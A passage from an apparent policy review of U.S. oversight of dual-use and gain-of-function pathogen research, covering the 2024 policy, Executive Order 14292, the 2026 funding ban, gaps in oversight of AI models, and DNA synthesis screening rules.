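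Category 2 covers the most dangerous experiments, those reasonably anticipated to create, use or transfer a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). A PEPP is a pathogen that an experiment has made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity, and that could seriously threaten public health, the health system or national security. Category 2 also includes work with extinct or eradicated pandemic pathogens, such as smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus. The pathogen must be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, but it need only cause moderate to severe disease, a lower threshold than under P3CO. The experiment can start with any pathogen, even one with no pandemic potential.

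The rules define "reasonably anticipated", a term the GAO had found undefined in P3CO. An outcome meets the definition if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they are not confident that it will happen. Under these rules, a project to alter a bat coronavirus related to SARS would have been much harder to exempt than it was in 2016. It could have fallen under Category 1 because of the containment it needs, and under Category 2 if experts saw a real chance that it would produce a pandemic virus.

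The scientist makes the first assessment and flags the project in the funding proposal. If the agency is interested in funding it, the university's committee checks the assessment, weighs the risks and benefits, and drafts a risk mitigation plan. The agency reviews Category 1 projects itself. It sends Category 2 projects to a panel at its parent department, whose members must not report directly to the head of the office that may fund the work. The panel gives advice, and the agency makes the final decision. In both categories, law enforcement and intelligence officials may contribute information. If the risk becomes apparent only during the research, the scientist must stop and notify the university and the agency.

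The main responsibility for spotting risky work moves from agency staff to scientists and universities, although an agency can still ask for a review of any project. The people who know the work best now make the first decision, but they also have the most to lose from a delay.

### What the policy asks of authors

The clauses on communication appear throughout the policy:

- Free and open communication of federally funded research remains a government goal, which officials are to pursue together with national security and public welfare.
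- Scientists should communicate Category 1 and 2 research responsibly throughout a project, and follow any measures in the approved risk mitigation plan.
- The university's committee drafts that plan, which covers communication as well as the experiments. Its members should understand that a project in either category can still go ahead and appear in print.
- The university can consult the agency if the committee thinks that the only workable measure is not to communicate the research.
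- For Category 2 projects, the P3CO criterion on responsible communication remains a condition of funding.
- Agencies should offer guidance on communication and stay in touch with journals.

The U.S. government guidance keeps the five options from 2014, which run from publishing everything to publishing nothing. It adds that scientists could put sensitive details in a system with controlled access, and it advises them to decide how to share their results when they propose the research. If a plan cannot reduce the risk enough, the agency can request "voluntary redaction", refuse to fund the project or end its funding. Classification was on the equivalent list in 2012 but is not on this one. But the policy still requires agencies to follow presidential directives, so NSDD-189 continues to apply.

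Redaction is nominally voluntary, but it becomes less so once an approved plan includes it, because the penalties for breaking a plan are much the same as in 2014. The longer list of agents would bring many more authors under such plans. The government also left the export-control problem unresolved, warning in a footnote that restrictions on publication may have consequences under export law.

### Section 6.2.2 and research on computers

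Section 6.2.2 of the policy is a single paragraph on in silico research, including the use of AI. The government "encourages" institutions to oversee research that could produce dual-use computational models "directly enabling the design" of a PEPP or a new biological agent or toxin, regardless of who funds the research. Institutions should assess the benefits and risks and decide whether the research should go ahead. Where appropriate, they should also draw up a risk mitigation plan that considers how to share the results and datasets responsibly.

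The policy's advice on in silico research is voluntary. It appears in a part of the policy on research outside its scope, and the U.S. government guidance states that the policy "does not cover in silico research". Scientists do not have to notify anyone, agencies do not have to approve a plan, and there is no penalty for ignoring the advice. The guidance suggests full, partial or no publication as possible responses, and says that best practices are still being developed.

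A university laboratory could train a model to predict which changes would make a virus spread more easily, the sort of tool section 6.2.2 is meant to address, and post it online without any review. If the laboratory then wanted federal money to test the predictions on a listed virus, it would have to go through the whole review process, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model. The wording is also unclear about general-purpose models. A model built to design useful proteins might also be able to design a toxin, and the policy does not explain when that counts as "directly enabling" it.

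### Comments and answers

OSTP had asked for comments on the planned changes in September 2023. The American Society for Microbiology, which has more than 36,000 members, supported a single set of rules in its response, *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*. It worried mainly that the scope would be too broad, that institutions would lack the money and expertise to comply, and that the rules would be hard to enforce. It expected institutions that had never done such reviews to have particular trouble, and proposed outside committees they could hire.

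The NSABB had wanted DURC review for all pathogens. OSTP suggested a narrower version based on risk groups and containment levels, and adopted something close to it. The society objected that this was still a list, and that lists go out of date and encourage "box-checking". In the guidance, the U.S. government defends risk groups as familiar to researchers and encourages scientists to watch for dangerous work with other pathogens. The society's objection is reasonable for new pathogens, but OSTP partly addressed it by including unclassified ones that need high containment, and Category 2 has no fixed list.

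The society also opposed extending the strictest review to "moderately" virulent pathogens, because the review might then cover research on common colds. OSTP lowered the threshold anyway, but kept the requirement that the pathogen could spread uncontrollably. The society wanted to keep the exemptions for vaccine and surveillance work, while the NSABB wanted to remove them. OSTP compromised by saying that such work is "not typically" in Category 2, but requiring scientists to stay alert for results that would put it there.

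The society, publisher of 15 journals, feared that merging the policies could block publication of important findings. Under the guidance, scientists should share information "to the fullest extent possible" while managing the risk of misuse, which offers some reassurance. The effect on publication would depend on the plans that agencies approved.

On AI, the society thought that in silico rules might be beyond the scope of the update. It saw no evidence of a real threat at the time and pointed out that computer models can replace riskier laboratory work. It suggested a National Academies review, which Biden's order soon provided for. OSTP kept its own advice voluntary. In August 2024, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could extend oversight to some privately funded research and assess how AI was changing the risks. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense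 noted that there was still no federal framework requiring AI developers to evaluate biological risks before releasing a model.

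## The 2025 executive order and the policies of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect. Research institutions had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Since 2012, officials had assumed that the government could fund nearly all dual-use research under the right conditions. Trump wanted it to stop funding the most dangerous research altogether.

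### Executive Order 14292

In the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research with too little oversight and of funding life sciences research in China. Research counts as DGOF if it could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

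Trump told OSTP to write guidance for suspending federally funded DGOF research at least until a new policy was ready. Agency heads could make exceptions but had to report them to OSTP. Agencies were to end funding for DGOF research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in any other country without adequate oversight. They were also to end funding for other life sciences research there that could reasonably threaten public health, public safety, and economic or national security.

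The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework for screening DNA orders and 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also gave OSTP 180 days to produce a strategy for risky research that receives no federal funding and to propose any legislation the strategy required. OSTP missed the first deadline by 15 months and the second by more than ten months. In July 2026 it was still leaving research without federal funding to a working group.

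Agencies also had to write new penalties into every life sciences grant and contract. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding immediately and become ineligible for new federal life sciences grants for up to five years. One scientist's violation can count against the whole institution. Recipients must agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. A false statement about a project could therefore lead to a fraud case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

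On June 18, 2025, NIH told grantee institutions to review all their projects by June 30 and report any that met the definition (Elliott, 2025). It suspended 40 projects that year, according to a *Science* article republished in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. OSTP had left the tuberculosis bacterium off its 2024 list for much the same reason. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, without using pathogens directly. NIH later suspended at least a few more projects.

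Trump had not cancelled the 2024 policy or postponed its start date, so it seems to have applied from May 6, 2025 until July 2026, in addition to the suspension. A project could therefore qualify for funding under the written policy and still be on hold.

### A ban in place of a review

OSTP approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20, 2026, and NIH announced it on July 28. It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier DURC and P3CO arrangements. Its seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects that agencies looked for in 2012, but almost everything else has changed.

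| | March 2012 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 listed agents and toxins | Any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm |
| Outcomes | Seven effects | Nearly the same seven, with the creation of mirror organisms added to the first |
| Further test | Someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences | The research could result in significant negative societal consequences |
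| If a project meets the test | The agency and the scientist agree on a risk mitigation plan; refusing funds is a last resort | The government may not fund it |

Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. In theory they could threaten all life on Earth. According to the *Science* article, no government had formally banned this research before, and some scientists think a ban is premature.

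The funding ban covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could have the serious consequences. If the research only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome, it is "potential DGOF", and an agency can fund it after an outside review confirms that it is not prohibited. The policy does not define "substantial risk", although a project's funding may depend on whether its risk is substantial or merely potential. A footnote makes the line less clear by adding a balancing test to the ban. If research will contribute to vaccines or treatments, reviewers should weigh that benefit against the possible harm.

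The policy has no list of agents, so it relies mainly on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences" to exclude ordinary microbiology. A study in which tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a drug could match the third outcome, on resistance to treatment. Whether it counts as DGOF then depends on how severe a reviewer thinks the consequences could be. The policy gives examples of such consequences, including a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses for an important farm product, but sets no threshold.

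Fouchier's and Kawaoka's H5N1 projects would be much easier to classify, and NIH would almost certainly have to refuse to fund them. Reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus would also be ineligible for funding.

The policy bars federal funding for any life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern in other foreign countries, regardless of risk. Before funding risky research in other countries with inadequate oversight, the agency must assess the threat and whether the institution can manage it.

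### Attestation and the review board

Every scientist who applies for federal life sciences funding must now state in writing whether the project meets either definition of DGOF. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate. If the project may meet one of the definitions, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits before applying. If an agency is interested in the project, the scientist and committee then write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, and the agency sends both to the new independent review body.

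One such board will serve the whole government. Its members will include officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and the government must publish their names. The board should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. It may also audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not DGOF. No earlier policy had a comparable check on projects that nobody had flagged.

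The risk mitigation plan, which in 2012 set the conditions under which DURC could go ahead, must now change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. If a funded project might still turn out to be DGOF, the scientist must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. Failing "to recognize and report" an unexpected result can bring the five-year ban, even if the scientist made an honest mistake.

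The ban largely does not cover privately funded research. A university that takes federal life sciences funds must report its privately funded DGOF research every year, and the government "strongly" encourages the university to prevent such work. OSTP acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all of this research would take new legislation. Trump had also ordered a public source of information on DGOF projects, including suspended ones, but the policy provides only for an annual report on the board's recommendations. It also lets agencies treat the reports on private research as business secrets.

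### What authors and journals must do

The ban settles many publication disputes in advance, because research that never receives money produces no paper. For potential DGOF research that the government does fund, the provisions on publication are short:

- The risk mitigation plan can require the authors to inform a journal's publisher before they submit a manuscript. It can also include "other information sharing management", which the policy does not explain.
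- If a journal advises authors to identify such research in their cover letters, they must describe their precautions, any conditions on information attached to their funding, and the status of the university's review.
- Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential DGOF research, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual.

Journals therefore have no new duties, but their editors may learn of sensitive work earlier than they did in the H5N1 case. An author who has agreed to notify a journal and fails to do so risks the new penalties.

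The July policy drops voluntary redaction and the five publication options in the earlier guidance. It does not mention NSDD-189, but existing rules, including export controls, still apply. Classification therefore presumably remains the formal way to restrict results, and the old problem with funders' reviews of manuscripts persists.

The policy also says that institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security" or the safety and security of life sciences research. This sentence could apply more broadly than the clauses on journals. It comes at the end of a passage on privately funded projects and may apply only to what universities disclose about those projects, but a cautious university lawyer could read it as covering papers too. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy is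 "not intended to impede" scientists who want to publish, but it also lists "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among the policy's aims.

The definition of "significant negative societal consequences" may matter more for publication than any of this. These consequences "could include an information hazard", a term that the policy does not define but that usually means a risk of harm from spreading true information. Suppose a laboratory wants to study a weakened strain that is very unlikely to cause an outbreak if it escapes, but the results might show how to make a dangerous strain worse. In 2012, officials would have treated this as a question of how to communicate the findings. Under the new wording, they could decide that the knowledge itself is the harmful consequence and refuse to fund the project, provided that the work also meets one of the seven outcomes.

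### Computer models and biological data

The policy does not prohibit research done entirely on computers, even if scientists develop models or use them "to design novel forms of biological agents", unless an entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The administration also wants more AI in science. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme launched in November 2025. That may help explain why the administration chose monitoring over restrictions.

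The government now expects less in one respect than it did in 2024, because the new policy has no equivalent of the voluntary advice on risky models in section 6.2.2 of the 2024 policy. Universities can still post such models online without federal review. The information-hazard wording does not cover them, because DGOF research has to involve a biological agent.

No general federal rule appears to limit the release of biological data or models, although export controls may apply in particular cases. The executive order does not address the subject, and the July policy leaves it to the monitoring group. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report from August 2026 (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), makes separate recommendations on biological data and on biological AI tools, and collects the legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI in an appendix.

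### The argument over the ban

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) promised independent assessments backed by enforcement and transparency. In the *Wall Street Journal*, he argued that funding agencies would no longer be able to evaluate their own work. The EcoHealth Alliance case supports his criticism, since NIH's own staff decided that HHS need not review the proposal. However, the new board is not fully independent, because the agencies set it up, officials sit on it, and the agency that wants to fund a project makes the final decision.

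Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, had argued for tighter rules for more than a decade and cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. He was less sure about the policy that followed, saying that the possibilities for carrying it out "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, in *Science*).

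Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. She pointed out that scientists often cannot predict an experiment's results, which is why they run it. She also accused the administration of treating scientists as the enemy and of betting that no serious epidemic would occur during its term.

The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, supports strong oversight but objected to the breadth of the prohibited categories. ASM (2026) warned that shutting down this research would "impede our ability as a nation" to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, he argued that the government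 should invest in safer facilities and training at home. He also found the instructions on weighing risks and benefits too broad and potentially confusing.

The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. The tuberculosis suspensions show how far officials can stretch a definition of this kind, although NIH made them under the order and the new board may still clear some of the projects. The penalties make the problem worse. A scientist who fails to report a DGOF result can lose five years of funding, while reporting too much only wastes time, so the safest choice is to report everything or study something else. Bhattacharya's supporters could reply that delaying a project does far less harm than a pandemic. That is a good reason to ban the few experiments that might start one, but it is a weaker defense of a definition that leaves other scientists unsure whether the ban covers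 their work.

### What had taken effect by December 2026

Clear guidance from the agencies could answer some of these objections. The policy gave the agencies 90 days, until October 2026, to set up the review board, and 120 days, until November, to issue guidance and publish the list of entities of concern. The policy's introduction allows 180 days for the guidance, but NIH's notice to grantees, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the 120 days given later in the text. Universities have 180 days, until January 2027, to form their committees and name a responsible official, and agencies have the same time to add the new terms to their grants.

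NIH said in the notice that the suspension would end once the guidance and the review board were in place. The projects were still on hold in early September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page. On September 25 the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, mentioned feedback from the research community on new implementation guidance, so some guidance seems to have been circulating by then. It is unclear whether the agencies had finished the guidance, appointed the board or published the list by early December, when both deadlines had passed.

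### Mandatory screening for federal grantees

The administration took a firmer position on synthetic DNA. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed requiring all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and enforcing this requirement instead of relying on voluntary attestation. The plan also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers and for the government to test advanced AI models for national security risks, including biological ones.

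On November 5, 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, which replaces the 2024 framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Under the old framework, suppliers attested to their own compliance. Now they must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will test both the systems and the suppliers, and maintain the list of sequences that screening should flag. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, up from three, and benchtop synthesisers must run only jobs that a verified system has authorised, apart from limited offline use. Violations carry the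 penalties from the 2025 order.

The rules take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but regretted that it binds only scientists with federal funding and expected it to create much more work for biosafety officers. Gronvall called screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

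Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. The White House hopes suppliers will screen every order, and those with many federally funded customers may find that simpler. NTI doubts that suppliers with only private customers will accept the cost, and notes that a later administration could change the policy.

A law requiring screening could cover the whole market and has unusually wide support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that making screening a condition of access to the American market could also lead foreign suppliers to screen, without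 an international agreement.

Congress has several bills on gene synthesis to choose from. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every company that sells to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The narrower Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would have NIST develop technical standards. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. NTI also proposes that the Commerce Department write binding rules within a year and that NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.
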